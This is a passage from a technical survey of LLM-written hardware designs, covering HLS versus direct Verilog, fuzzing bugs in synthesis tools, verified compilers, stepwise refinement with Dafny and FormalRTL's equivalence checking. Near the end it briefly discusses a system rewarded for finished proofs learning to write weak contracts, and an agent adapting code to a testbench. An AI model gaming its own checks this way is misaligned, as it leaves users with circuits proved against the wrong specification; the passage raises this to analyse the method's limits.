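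| Model | Direct Verilog: pass@1 | Direct Verilog: pass@10 | Via C++: pass@1 | Via C++: pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

C++ helped every model, but it helped most on the first attempt. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lead from using C++ shrinks from 16 points to 4 when the model gets ten attempts. Its score via C++ barely rises with more attempts, so it apparently fails on the same problems each time. Some of these problems involve Karnaugh maps, which are grids of 0s and 1s from which an engineer reads a formula. None of the four models read these grids correctly, and the HLS tool turned their wrong formulas into valid Verilog.

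Swaroopa and colleagues left out 62 problems that need registers because they didn't consider the comparison fair. In Verilog the designer decides what happens in each clock cycle, whereas an HLS tool makes most of those decisions itself. They published the study in 2025 with "for Combinational Circuits" in its title.

Timing and interfaces explain why later results look so different. Fu and colleagues also tried C with the HLS tool Bambu, and only 3% to 10% of the designs passed. Bambu accepted almost all the C code, but gave the circuits start and done signals that the testbenches couldn't operate. The low pass rate mostly reflects this interface mismatch, so it is weak evidence of how well LLMs write C.

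*HINT* compared the two routes on five larger circuits that had to finish in a fixed number of cycles, starting from existing C programs. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote correct Verilog directly for all five, while an established method that has the LLM rewrite the C for an HLS tool succeeded on one. Two of that method's other circuits missed the required number of cycles, and it produced no usable result for the last two. By then the LLM was good enough at Verilog that going through HLS did more harm than good, at least where the specification included timing.

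LLMs have also become much better at writing the C++. In *FPGA-GEN* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol wrote five programs for each of 85 tasks in an HLS benchmark. The tool turned all 425 into circuits, and 407 passed the benchmark's tests. The other 18 show that the tool can accept a program that is incomplete or wrong. Eight were encryption programs that lacked a function the tests needed, and ten gave wrong answers on tasks such as computing a sine or aligning two sequences. The tests run the C++ program, not the circuit, so they don't check the tool's translation.

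Fixed rules also tend to produce bulky circuits. *CorrectHDL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used HLS only to make a reference model. GPT-5 wrote the Verilog for 12 designs, including an AES encryption circuit and a small processor, and corrected it whenever its simulated outputs differed from those of the HLS version. The resulting circuits were on average 25% smaller than the HLS versions and used 27% less power. But between 25% and 69% of attempts at a complete design still failed, depending on the design, and the successful ones had been shown to match the reference only on the tested inputs. The reference itself can also be wrong, because HLS tools have bugs.

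## Bugs in rule-based tools, and compilers with proofs

HLS and logic synthesis tools follow fixed rules, so they don't make random mistakes as an LLM does. But a wrong rule causes the same error in every circuit it applies to, and an engineer whose source code is correct has little reason to suspect the tool. Researchers have found wrong rules in almost every tool they tested by fuzzing, which means running the tool on many randomly generated inputs.

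### Fuzzing logic synthesis

Herklotz and Wickerson (2020), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, present Verismith, a program that writes random Verilog. Its designs never divide by zero, select a bit that doesn't exist or drive one wire from two sources, so each has exactly one correct behaviour. A synthesis tool turns the design into a netlist, and an equivalence checker compares the two for all inputs. If they differ, Verismith keeps removing parts of the design until only a few lines that trigger the fault remain. The campaign took 18,000 hours of processor time:

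| Tool | Random designs | Wrong netlists |
|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 27.1% |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 2.3% |
| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 2.4% |
| XST 14.7 | 47,992 | 1.1% |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | 0% |
| Quartus Prime Lite 19.1 | 43 | 39.5% |

The percentages show how often random code triggers a fault, so they are a poor guide to the number of faults. For example, all 17 Quartus Prime Lite failures came from one function, `$signed`. Herklotz and Wickerson reported seven designs that Yosys or Vivado translated wrongly, three that made them crash, and one bug in Icarus Verilog, the simulator VerilogEval uses to check answers.

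One of the Yosys bugs affected this module:

```verilog
module top (output y, input [2:0] w);
  assign y = 1'b1 >> (w * 3'b110);
endmodule
```

The circuit multiplies `w` by 6 and shifts a single 1 to the right by the result. Both factors have three bits, so Verilog keeps only the lowest three bits of the product. When `w` is 4, the product is 24, or 011000 in binary, which is cut to 000. The 1 should therefore not move, and `y` should be 1. Yosys had a rule that replaced a multiplication followed by a shift with a simpler circuit, but the rule did not truncate the product. The netlist shifted by 24 instead, and `y` was 0. The other seven values of `w` give the right output, so the netlist would have passed a testbench that skipped 4.

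Verismith's equivalence check uses Yosys to read the Verilog. If Yosys misreads a design, it can make the same mistake on both sides of the comparison, and the check can miss the error. The proofs about LLM-written Verilog in *Natural Synthesis* and by Jin and colleagues also rely on Yosys to read the Verilog, so a translation error could lead to a valid proof about the wrong circuit.

### Fuzzing high-level synthesis

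In 2021 the same group tested four HLS tools on 6,700 random C programs. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of High-Level Synthesis Tools*, by Herklotz, Du and colleagues, compared the results of the simulated circuits with those of the same programs compiled with GCC, an ordinary C compiler. Of these programs, 1,191 crashed at least one tool or made it produce a circuit with a wrong result. Bambu failed on 918 programs, LegUp on 167, Vivado HLS on 83 and Intel's compiler on 26. Bambu's count dropped to 17 in a development version that fixed one of the reported bugs. The team didn't have time to analyse every failure, but it identified at least eight separate bugs.

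One of these programs shifts a 32-bit number two places to the right, one place at a time. The circuit that Vivado HLS generated from it dropped one bit and returned 006535FF in hexadecimal instead of 046535FF. Vivado HLS is the predecessor of Vitis HLS, which Swaroopa and colleagues used to turn LLM-written C++ into Verilog.

### Newer releases

Those releases are old, and vendors have fixed many of the faults, but updates also introduce new ones. One group of C programs failed in Vivado HLS 2018.3, passed in 2019.1 and failed again in 2019.2.

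Fuzzing still finds bugs in recent versions of synthesis tools. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, take an existing design, find code that had no effect in simulation, and delete it or insert other code there. The new design should behave like the old one after synthesis. In five months they reported 15 bugs from tests of Yosys, Vivado and Quartus, nine of which developers confirmed as new. The nine confirmed bugs are the safer count, since simulation can't prove that code never has an effect. Many of the Yosys and Vivado faults in *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) are crashes, which can't put a wrong circuit on a chip.

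*SynFuzz* (2025) looks for differences between the RTL of existing designs and their netlists. The netlist of one RSA encryption circuit never produced ciphertext. Several parts of the RTL drove the same register, so the designer was at least partly to blame. An LLM could easily make the same mistake.

The step after logic synthesis, which places a netlist on an FPGA and routes its wires, has bugs too. Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026), in *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, tested this step in Vivado 2024.2, where it also simplifies the circuit. Of 57,316 random netlists, about 3.3% came out with a different function. The team traced failures to two bugs, and AMD, which makes Vivado, has confirmed and fixed one of them. The method can't detect errors in the placement and routing themselves, such as two wires that end up on the same connection.

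Simulators have similar problems. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (2026) cites a bug report from the same year about Verilator, a free simulator. If a module contains copies of itself and the user selects it as the top of the design, the modules inside it disappear.

LLMs imitate the code people write, which is much less strange than the random code used to measure these percentages. A generated module therefore probably triggers these bugs far less often. For most LLM-written circuits, a mistake in the Verilog is a greater risk than a tool bug. Tool bugs become important once someone has proved the Verilog correct, because the proof doesn't cover what the tools do next.

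### Vericert, from C to Verilog

One remedy is to prove the compiler correct. Such proofs are too long for people to check reliably, so researchers write them in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step with a small trusted core called the kernel.

Herklotz, Pollard and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of High-Level Synthesis*, did this for an HLS tool called Vericert. It extends CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in the proof assistant Coq. CompCert breaks the C program into simple instructions, and Vericert turns them into a state machine that carries out one instruction at a time. Here is part of the result for a program that adds up the numbers from 0 to 4 and returns the sum plus 2 (the comments are not in the original):

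```verilog
// in the process that computes values
3'd6: reg_2 <= reg_2 + (reg_1 + 32'd0);    // acc += i
3'd5: reg_1 <= reg_1 + 32'd1;              // i++
// in the process that chooses the next state
3'd7: if (reg_1 == reg_3) state <= 2'd3;   // i == max: leave the loop
      else state <= 3'd6;
```

The theorem says that if Vericert produces a circuit V from a program C, and C has no undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array, then every behaviour of V is also a behaviour of C. If the circuit above finishes with the result 12, so does the program, and if a circuit runs forever, so does its program. The theorem doesn't limit how many clock cycles the circuit takes, and it allows Vericert to reject a program.

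The 2021 version of Vericert handles 32-bit integers, local arrays, loops and function calls, but not floating-point numbers, recursion or global variables. The programs it compiles can't take any input, so each circuit computes one fixed result. This means it can't produce an arbiter, which has to respond to new requests in every cycle.

Herklotz and colleagues say that users have to trust only two parts of Vericert, the mathematical definitions of C and of Verilog. The Verilog definition is 431 lines long. Their own tests show that users have to trust more than that. They ran Vericert on 155,267 random C programs, and it rejected about three quarters of them, mostly because of unsupported features. Of the rest, 40,379 gave the right result and 39 gave a wrong one, which the theorem seems to rule out. The cause was the unproved program that prints the finished circuit as text, which wrote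 `!` where it should have written `~`. The two operators agree on a single bit, but for the four-bit value 0101, `~` gives 1010 and `!` gives 0. After the team fixed this, all 39 passed. Users also have to trust Coq's kernel and the software that turns the Coq code into a runnable program.

The team compared Vericert with LegUp, an HLS tool without a proof, on 27 numerical programs. Vericert's circuits were about 10% larger and took 27 times as long to run. Most of the delay came from division, which Vericert fits into a single clock cycle, so the whole circuit needs a slow clock. With division rewritten as a loop of simpler operations, Vericert's circuits took twice as long as LegUp's. They are slower because Vericert lacks optimisations that LegUp has, not because of the proof itself, though each new optimisation needs its own proof or check. In *Hyperblock Scheduling for Verified High-Level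 Synthesis*, Herklotz and Wickerson (2024) added an optimisation that rearranges the instructions, which made Vericert's circuits 2.1 times faster.

### Lutsig, from Verilog to gates

Vericert's proof ends at Verilog. *Lutsig* (Lööw, 2021) presents a compiler from Verilog to netlists for one class of FPGAs. The netlists consist of registers, carry cells for fast addition, and lookup tables, which are small memories that can implement any function of up to six inputs.

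Lööw used the proof assistant HOL4 to prove that if the Verilog and the netlist receive the same inputs, their registers hold the same values after any number of clock cycles. The theorem covers only the registers that the user asks to keep, because Lutsig may remove others, and it doesn't guarantee their values if the Verilog runs into an error, such as an array index out of range. The final step, which fits the logic into lookup tables, has no general proof. Instead, an unverified program chooses the arrangement, and HOL4 then proves that each result is equivalent to the original logic, using a SAT solver whose answers HOL4 checks.

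Lööw's main argument for working inside a proof assistant is that separate proofs can be combined. The example is a filter that outputs the average of its last four inputs. Lööw proved that the design computes this average, that its Verilog version behaves like the design, and that the netlist behaves like the Verilog. The combined theorem relates the netlist directly to the definition of the average without mentioning Verilog, so it would hold even if Lutsig's interpretation of Verilog differed from everyone else's. With separate tools, the netlist can be wrong even when each step is correct under its own interpretation.

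Verilog makes such mismatches likely. In simulation, a bit can have the value X, meaning "unknown", and an `if` whose condition is X always takes the `else` branch. Synthesis tools commonly treat X as "don't care" and may choose either branch. A module can therefore pass its testbench and still be synthesized into gates that behave differently, even though no tool has a bug. Lutsig treats X as an arbitrary choice between 0 and 1, so a proof about the Verilog has to cover both. It also rejects any module that uses both `=` and `<=` on the same variable. Yosys accepted such modules in 2021 and silently mistranslated some of them.

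Lutsig supports only a small part of Verilog. The 2021 version handles a single module and doesn't support shifts, "less than" comparisons or `assign` statements, so it can't compile the fixed-priority arbiter, which consists of two `assign` statements.

For the averaging filter, Lutsig used 32 lookup tables and Vivado used 29. For the loop program that Vericert translated above, Lutsig used 1,087 and Vivado used 59, mostly because Lutsig turns each `case` statement into a long chain of comparisons. The loop program went from C to gates through two verified compilers, but no single theorem covers the whole translation. One compiler's proof is in Coq and the other's is in HOL4, and Lööw had to edit the Verilog by hand between the two compilers.

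Other verified compilers avoid Verilog's complications by starting from a different language. *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis* (Braibant and Chlipala, 2013) presents one for Fe-Si, a small high-level language. *Let it Flow* (2026) describes a verified compiler for asynchronous dataflow, in which each operation starts when its inputs arrive.

### LLMs and proof assistants

An LLM could also write its circuit directly in a proof assistant. In *CktFormalizer*, the LLM writes in Sparkle, the typed language built on Lean. Types don't determine what a circuit does, so someone still has to state what it should do and prove that it does. *CktFormalizer* describes Sparkle as a "formally verifiable" compiler. This is a weaker claim than "verified" because it means only that proofs are possible, not that anyone has proved a theorem like Vericert's.

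Li mentions Proof2Silicon, a 2025 system in which the LLM writes verified software that other tools can then translate into hardware. The proof covers only the software, so an error in the translation could still make the circuit wrong. Braibant and Chlipala raised this objection to HLS in 2013, arguing that verifying the source program is useless if the compiler introduces bugs.

LLMs can also write the proofs. In *CircuitProver* (2026), LLM agents prove properties of circuits in Lean, drawing on a library of reusable circuit proofs. The LLM doesn't have to be reliable, because Lean's kernel rejects any proof with a gap. A person still has to read the theorem to check that it states the right property.

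The same approach could reduce the work needed to build verified compilers. Vericert took about 18 person-months to build, 15 of them spent on proofs. If LLMs can write most of the proofs, adding the missing optimisations and language features would probably take much less effort.

### Checking the gates too

Until verified compilers can handle ordinary designs, the practical alternative is to check each netlist. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Case For FPGA Equivalence Checking* reports that equivalence checking between RTL and netlist has replaced almost all gate-level simulation for custom chips. It is less established for FPGAs, where engineers may spend days tracking down a synthesis error on the finished device. Herklotz and Wickerson report that engineers often skip post-synthesis checks or postpone them until late in the project.

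Unlike a verified compiler, this approach works with any synthesis tool and allows every optimisation, but it needs a new check for each version of the design. For an LLM-written module, this check extends a proof about the RTL to the gates.

Placement and routing come later still, when most verification is over. Cosgrove and colleagues cite a NASA handbook that recommends simulating the design with the timing of the finished layout. This simulation is slow and only as thorough as the testbench. Even Lööw's filter depended on Vivado for placement and routing. The second bug Cosgrove and colleagues found, which AMD has not yet confirmed, is in how Vivado simplifies carry cells. Lutsig's netlists use the same cells for every addition, so a bug of this kind could break a circuit after its proof is complete.

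## Building a circuit in steps that are each proved

A verified compiler preserves the behaviour of its source program, including any mistakes in it. Stepwise refinement starts earlier, from a statement of what the circuit must do, and reaches the code through small steps that each need a proof. Ralph-Johan Back worked out rules for this in a 1978 thesis on software. Hardware designers have rarely used the method because people have to choose the steps, which takes a lot of skilled effort. In 2026 Li, Samuel Mandell and David Pan at the University of Texas at Austin used an LLM to choose the steps instead. In their framework the LLM proposes each design decision, and a program called the refinement engine carries it out only if a prover accepts it.

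### Narrowing a specification down to a circuit

A specification usually permits many behaviours. A version Q refines a version P, written P ⊑ Q, if P permits everything that Q permits. A derivation is a chain of such refinements:

```
specification ⊑ version 1 ⊑ version 2 ⊑ … ⊑ code
```

The intermediate versions are part specification and part code. No version permits a behaviour that an earlier one ruled out, so the finished code can't do anything the specification forbids. Refining one fragment also refines the whole version around it, so the engine can work on one fragment at a time without proving the rest again.

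Suppose the two-client arbiter has a single requirement, that it never grants both clients at once, and the LLM first sets g1 = r1. The remaining specification is smaller and requires only that g2 is never 1 when r1 is 1. If the LLM proposes g2 = r2, the prover has to show that r1 and r2 are never both 1. Both can be 1, so the engine rejects the step. The engine accepts g2 = r2 & ~r1, which gives the fixed-priority arbiter.

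A step can also pass its proof but leave requirements that no circuit can meet. For example, the LLM may replace a requirement with a stronger one that every request gets its grant in the same cycle. This is a legitimate refinement, but if two requests arrive together, no circuit can satisfy it without giving both grants at once, which is not allowed. The engine then has to backtrack to an earlier version and try a different choice.

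### Contracts for circuits that never stop

In software, a specification of this kind describes the start and end of a program fragment. If the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition must hold at the end. Most circuits have no end, so Breuer, Delgado Kloos and colleagues (1996), in *A Refinement Calculus for VHDL*, added a condition that must hold for as long as the circuit runs. (VHDL is another hardware description language.) Their first example is an oscillator, whose output Q switches between 0 and 1:

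```
[ T = 0  |  Q = ⌊T⌋ mod 2  |  false ]
```

T is the time, and ⌊T⌋ is T rounded down. The circuit starts at time 0, and Q is 0 in even time units and 1 in odd ones. The last condition, `false`, can never hold, so the circuit may never stop. Breuer and colleagues derived VHDL code from this in three steps, using six laws. They made every choice by hand.

Li keeps the three conditions and adds a fourth for assumptions about the circuit's surroundings. The result is a contract of the form `w : [pre, dur, post] | env`:

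| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | The signals that the circuit may change |
| pre | What holds when the circuit starts |
| dur | What the circuit must maintain throughout its run |
| post | What must hold if it stops (`false` if it never does) |
| env | What the circuit may assume about its environment |

For the arbiter, mutual exclusion would go in `dur`, and the assumption that clients hold their requests until they get a grant would go in `env`. The conditions can use temporal operators, including some that refer to the past. "Eventually" takes an upper limit, so the arbiter's contract would have to require a grant within, say, 16 cycles.

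Contracts and code are both written in subsets of Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications. Dafny turns each claim about a program into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, which is like a SAT solver but also handles arithmetic. *Proof2Silicon* (2025) also uses Dafny, but only to verify software. Li's code describes what each register does in each clock cycle, so it needs much less translation to become Verilog after it is proved.

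### What the LLM decides and what Dafny proves

The refinement engine has 26 core laws. Each one contains a template with blanks for the LLM to fill in, a list of conditions that Dafny must prove (the proof obligations), and a transformation that the engine then applies mechanically. The LLM never edits the program. Four of the laws, as the June 2026 version of the paper defined them, are:

| Law | The LLM chooses | Dafny must prove |
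|---|---|---|
| Strengthen During | A new `dur` | The new `dur` implies the old one |
| Parallel Composition | Two processes, each with its own `dur` | The two conditions together imply the original `dur` |
| Iteration | An invariant for an endless process | The invariant holds at the start and implies `dur` |
| Non-Blocking Assignment | A new value for a register | The required result holds once the register has that value |

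A typical derivation starts by rewriting the temporal operators as conditions on the current and next states, a step that requires no decisions. The LLM then decides whether to divide the module into several processes. For each process, the Iteration law reduces an endless run to a single clock cycle, and later laws supply the code for that cycle.

When two processes read each other's outputs, the proof of each relies on the other's `dur`, which looks circular. The second example from Breuer and colleagues, a one-bit memory made of two halves, shows when this reasoning is safe. Each half's output depends on the other's output one time unit earlier, so if both halves have behaved correctly so far, both will behave correctly in the next time unit, and so on forever. If they reacted to each other within the same instant, both could go wrong together without contradicting either proof.

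In the June version, a derivation took 7.1 steps on average, and Li suggested combining laws to shorten it. The later revision has 11 compositional laws, each of which combines several core laws into one step. This saves time because fewer steps mean fewer LLM calls, and most of the run time is spent waiting for the LLM. The compositional laws are derived from the core laws, so they add no new assumptions.

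### Deriving a greatest-common-divisor circuit

Li's worked example is a module called `euclid` with two 8-bit registers, a and b, which start with two positive numbers. The module has to find their greatest common divisor (gcd), the largest number that divides both. According to the prompt, the gcd of the two registers must never change, and when the registers become equal, their common value is the result. In simplified notation, the contract is:

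```
a, b : [ pre:  a > 0 and b > 0,
         dur:  gcd(a, b) = gcd(init(a), init(b)),
         post: false ]  |  env: true
```

Here init(a) and init(b) are the starting values. The contract defines gcd but not how to compute it, so the algorithm is chosen during the derivation.

The LLM applies the Iteration law with a single process and proposes `pre` and `dur` together as the invariant, meaning that both registers are positive and their gcd equals the original gcd. Dafny has to prove that the invariant holds at the start, when a and b still have their initial values, and that it implies `dur`, which is one of its parts. The engine then replaces the endless process with a specification for one cycle, in which the code may assume the invariant at the beginning and must restore it by the end.

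The LLM, unlike the solver in bounded synthesis, picks the invariant before any circuit exists. Li argues that this is much easier than finding an invariant for finished hardware, because strengthening `dur` a little is often enough.

The LLM divides the cycle into three cases, one of which always applies: a > b, b > a or a = b.

**The updates.** For a > b, the LLM proposes a := a − b, the step in Euclid's ancient algorithm. The proof obligation is:

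```
a > b  and  b > 0  and  gcd(a, b) = gcd(init(a), init(b))
    implies
a − b > 0  and  b > 0  and  gcd(a − b, b) = gcd(init(a), init(b))
```

The first two parts of the conclusion are simple arithmetic. For the third, any number that divides both a and b also divides a − b, and any number that divides both a − b and b also divides their sum, a. So (a, b) and (a − b, b) have the same common divisors and therefore the same gcd. The case b > a works the same way with b := b − a. In the last case the registers keep their values.

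In Li's derivation, a proposal fails its check, forcing the engine to backtrack. A plausible mistake of this kind would be to split into only two cases, a ≥ b and b > a, with the same two subtractions. When a and b are equal, the first case would set a to a − b, which is 0. The gcd would still be right, since gcd(0, b) = b, but Dafny would reject the update because the invariant requires a to be positive. The engine could then return to the split and ask for a different one.

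The rejection would prevent a real bug. With a at 0, the circuit would subtract 0 from b in every later cycle, and the registers would never be equal again. They would hold the right answer for only one cycle, so a testbench that reads the result as soon as they are equal would miss the bug.

**Progress.** The contract doesn't ensure that the registers ever become equal. A circuit that never changes a or b satisfies it, because their gcd stays constant. To keep the example short, Li leaves progress out of the contract and proves it separately with a ranking function, a quantity that falls in every cycle until the work is done. Here the quantity is a + b, which falls by b in the first case and by a in the second. Both a and b are at least 1, and a positive whole number can't keep falling forever, so the registers must eventually become equal.

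Translated into Verilog, the process is:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (a > b)      a <= a - b;
  else if (b > a) b <= b - a;
```

If the registers start at 12 and 8, they hold 4 and 8 after one cycle and 4 and 4 after two, while a + b falls from 20 to 12 to 8. The engine records every step, so a reviewer can see why the first subtraction is allowed by tracing that line back to the case a > b, the invariant and the sentence in the prompt they came from.

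### How often it succeeds

The June version reported results on all 156 VerilogEval problems. It used Claude Opus 4.6 for contracts and planning and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 for everything else. The comparison gave the other two methods ten attempts per problem:

| Method | Attempts | Solved | Average time | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise refinement | 1 | 144 | 221 s | 61,800 |
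| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 10 | 136 | 53 s | 6,900 |
| VeriMaAS, a multi-agent system | 10 | 141 | – | 17,100 |

Only 2.6% of the steps reached a dead end. Time and tokens grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, so Li expects the method to scale to complex designs. But these are small modules, and a large design may need invariants that are much harder to guess than the one for `euclid`. The framework already did a little worse on circuits with registers (66 of 74) than on those without (78 of 82).

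The later revision tested the framework with two Gemini models on the 210 sound problems from the benchmark audit, without giving it access to the golden testbenches. The framework solved 201 to 202 problems, depending on the model, compared with 198 to 200 for a single call and 202 to 203 for MAGE under the same conditions.

A lead of two or three problems over plain generation is too small to mean much. The lead in June was larger even though plain Opus had ten attempts, but the models and problems were different. Recent models solve nearly all of these problems unaided, so no method can raise the pass rate much.

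Proving each step takes much less time than generating it. In the revised experiments, Dafny accounted for 4% to 13% of the run time, and the LLM took most of the rest.

### What the proof adds

Unlike a passed testbench, a finished derivation covers every input the contract allows, in every cycle. It also doesn't need a reference design.

A proof is more useful when the contract differs more from the code. The contract for `euclid` contains no algorithm, so the proof establishes something that isn't obvious from reading the code. For the VerilogEval problem that reverses eight bits, the contract would be a list of which output equals which input. The code is the same list in a different notation, so the proof adds little. Many benchmark problems are like this, so they are a poor way to show what the method can do.

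The eight or nine failures on sound problems are consistent with the proofs, because a derivation may never finish, or the contract may differ from what the testbench expects. Li's analysis of the 12 failures in June gives examples of such differences. Eight designs used different timing or a different reset state from the reference design, and Li considers their behaviour correct. Three had ambiguous prompts, and one broke a requirement that wasn't about function. A user who needed the reference's exact timing would still have received the wrong circuit with a valid proof, because the contract didn't specify the timing.

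### Why it should fail the contradictory problems

The revised framework solved none of the nine problems whose prompt and testbench contradict each other. One of them is VerilogEval's problem 62, a module that outputs one of two inputs. *EvolVE* (2026), which repaired the benchmark for its experiments, found that the prompt and the reference design disagree about which input the module should select when the signal `sel` is 1. If the contract follows the prompt, Dafny rejects any step towards the other choice, which is the only one the testbench accepts. A pass would have meant that there was an error in the contract or after the proof.

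*A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes the same effect in VeriRefine, a system without step-by-step proofs. VeriRefine left six designs unsolved on VerilogEval and RTLLM, three of them because of such conflicts. In one of the three, a frequency divider, the prompt names the module `freq_diveven`, but the testbench uses the name `freq_divbyeven` and requires division by six, a number that appears nowhere in the prompt. The other two designs passed VeriRefine's own tests, which it writes from the prompt alone, but failed the official testbenches.

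The framework's passing none of the nine problems is weak evidence for refinement, since a single call and MAGE without access to the testbench also passed at most one. When MAGE had access, it changed its code to match what the testbench expected. The framework can't do this while it works, because its feedback comes from Dafny, which checks only the contract.

An LLM that had memorised a reference design might still write a contract describing that design instead of what the prompt asks for, and every later proof would then be about the wrong behaviour. The nine failures suggest that this didn't happen on these problems.

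Li also proposes training the system on finished derivations so that it improves with experience. A proof is harder to exploit than a testbench, but the system also writes the contracts it has to prove. An LLM rewarded for completing proofs could learn to write weak contracts, like `euclid`'s, which doesn't require progress.

### The limits of the guarantee

Dafny can check that a contract is well formed, but not that it expresses what the user wanted. The framework uses a second LLM call to compare the contract with the prompt, but a person still has to make the final judgement. Judging a contract as short as the one for `euclid` is less work than reviewing the circuit.

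Some circuits don't fit the contract language. It evaluates each module once per clock cycle, so a design with several clocks has to be split into parts that each have one. The proofs then cover the parts, but signals that cross between clocks, a common source of faults, presumably need a separate check. The framework also doesn't support latches, a level-sensitive form of storage. A latch copies its input while a control signal is 1, so its value can change mid-cycle, whereas the registers in these contracts change only at clock edges.

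The trusted base also includes the laws, Dafny and its solver, and the program that translates the finished code into Verilog. In the June version, the translation stage used 11% of all tokens, so an LLM was still involved after the last proof. The revision replaced the LLM in this stage with a fixed-rule generator, which removes the random errors. However, nobody has proved the generator correct, and Vericert's 39 wrong circuits came from the same kind of unproved final step.

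A user who doesn't want to trust the translator could add the contract's conditions to the Verilog as assertions and run a model checker on it. This should be easier than checking an ordinary LLM-written module, because the derivation supplies the invariant. For `euclid`, the checker would only have to confirm that the invariant holds at the start and that one clock cycle preserves it.

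## Repairing generated code until a proof succeeds

In most systems that combine LLMs with provers, the LLM writes a complete module and then repairs it using counterexamples from a formal tool, whereas stepwise refinement proves each design decision before the finished code exists. *Natural Synthesis* tests this repair method on temporal-logic problems. Few engineers have a complete temporal-logic specification, so other systems check the code against a C program or a set of assertions.

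### Asking a solver for a difference

An equivalence checker joins the two circuits into one, called a miter. Both circuits get the same inputs, and an exclusive-or gate (`^` in Verilog) outputs 1 if their results differ. For two versions of the arbiter's second grant, the miter is:

```verilog
module miter (input r1, input r2, output differ);
  wire g2_old = r2 & ~r1;
  wire g2_new = ~(r1 | ~r2);
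  assign differ = g2_old ^ g2_new;
endmodule
```

The checker translates the miter into clauses and uses a SAT solver to search for inputs that make `differ` 1. Here the solver proves that none exist, so the two versions are equivalent. If an LLM had written `r2` for the new version, the solver would have returned r1 = r2 = 1.

If a circuit has registers, its outputs also depend on earlier inputs. The checker can make one copy of the miter for each clock cycle, pass the register values from each copy to the next, and search for a difference within the first k cycles. This is bounded model checking, and it doesn't rule out a difference after cycle k. The repair system in *REFORGE* (Hossain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) records "verified" only for a miter without registers. Otherwise it records "bounded" with the number of cycles, which it chooses from the width of the largest counter and the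 depth of the pipeline, up to 64. For an 8-bit counter without a pipeline, it checks 16 cycles, so it would miss an error that appears only when the counter passes 255.

### Induction for circuits with memory

A method called k-induction can cover endless runs with two finite checks:

1. The property holds in the first k cycles after the start.
2. Whenever the property has held for k cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one.

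If both succeed, the property holds forever. To prove two circuits equivalent, the property is that `differ` is 0.

The second check considers every state in which the registers could be, including states that the circuit never reaches. This can make it fail for a true property. The following counter runs from 0 to 5, starts again at 0, and pauses while `en` is 0:

```verilog
module count6 (input clk, input en, output reg [2:0] c);
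  initial c = 0;
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (en) c <= (c == 5) ? 0 : c + 1;
endmodule
```

The counter never reaches 7. With k = 1, however, the solver objects that c could be 6, which satisfies the property, and then become 7. A larger k doesn't help, because the counter could pause at 6 for k cycles first. (Some checkers exclude such pauses by requiring k different states, but the k they need can be enormous for large circuits.)

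The remedy is to prove the stronger property that c is at most 5. This is true at the start, and from any value up to 5 the counter either stays the same, rises to at most 5, or returns to 0. Both checks therefore succeed with k = 1, and a counter that never exceeds 5 can't reach 7. c ≤ 5 is an inductive invariant, like the numbering that bounded synthesis finds along with its circuit. Until someone supplies it, the tool can't prove the property or produce a real run that violates it.

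### FormalRTL and its C reference models

Before designing an arithmetic circuit, chip companies often write a C or C++ program that computes the same results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRTL*, use such a program as the specification. (This is Kezhi Li, not the Li behind the refinement framework.) An HLS tool would translate the C program by fixed rules. In FormalRTL the LLM writes the RTL itself, and a checker compares it with the program. The work has four stages:

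- **Planning.** The C compiler Clang splits the program into functions and determines which ones call which. Each function becomes a hardware module, so the division doesn't depend on an LLM's judgement. GPT-4.1 then rewrites the design's written description for each module.
- **Generation.** GPT-5 starts with the functions that call no others and works upwards. For each one it gets the C code, the description and the finished modules below it. It writes the RTL and a harness, a short program that gives the C function and the circuit the same inputs and requires the same outputs. If the circuit needs several cycles, the harness also fixes when the result is due.
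- **Checking.** An academic tool, hw-cbmc, turns both sides into one logical formula and searches for a difference. The C function ends after a limited number of steps and the circuit answers after a fixed number of cycles, so a bounded check can cover the whole calculation.
- **Repair.** After a syntax error, the LLM gets the lines around it. After a mismatch, it gets a counterexample cut down to the function and signals that disagree. GPT-4.1 makes the first five attempts at a patch, and GPT-5 takes over if they fail. The limit is 20.

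The proofs depend on the harness, which an LLM also writes. If a harness assumed that one operand is never zero, the check would skip that case and still succeed. Li and colleagues put examples in the prompt to get the harness's structure right. It would be safer to generate the harness by fixed rules from the list of inputs and outputs, or at least to have an engineer read it.

### What FormalRTL achieved

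The benchmark consists of operations on 16-bit floating-point numbers from Berkeley SoftFloat, a public C library, and addition and multiplication in HiFloat8, an 8-bit format for the Ascend AI chips. There are 23 modules, and the team ran each one 20 times. On average, 49% of first attempts passed the equivalence check, and 96% did after repair. Some of the results are:

| Module | Lines of RTL, with the modules it uses | First attempt correct | Correct after repair |
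|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-zero counter | 49 | 90% | 100% |
| 16-bit multiplier | 566 | 15% | 95% |
| Subtraction step of the 16-bit adder | 700 | 5% | 95% |
| 16-bit adder | 1,130 | 65% | 100% |
| HiFloat8 adder | 818 | 70% | 100% |
| HiFloat8 adder with registers | 982 | 20% | 70% |

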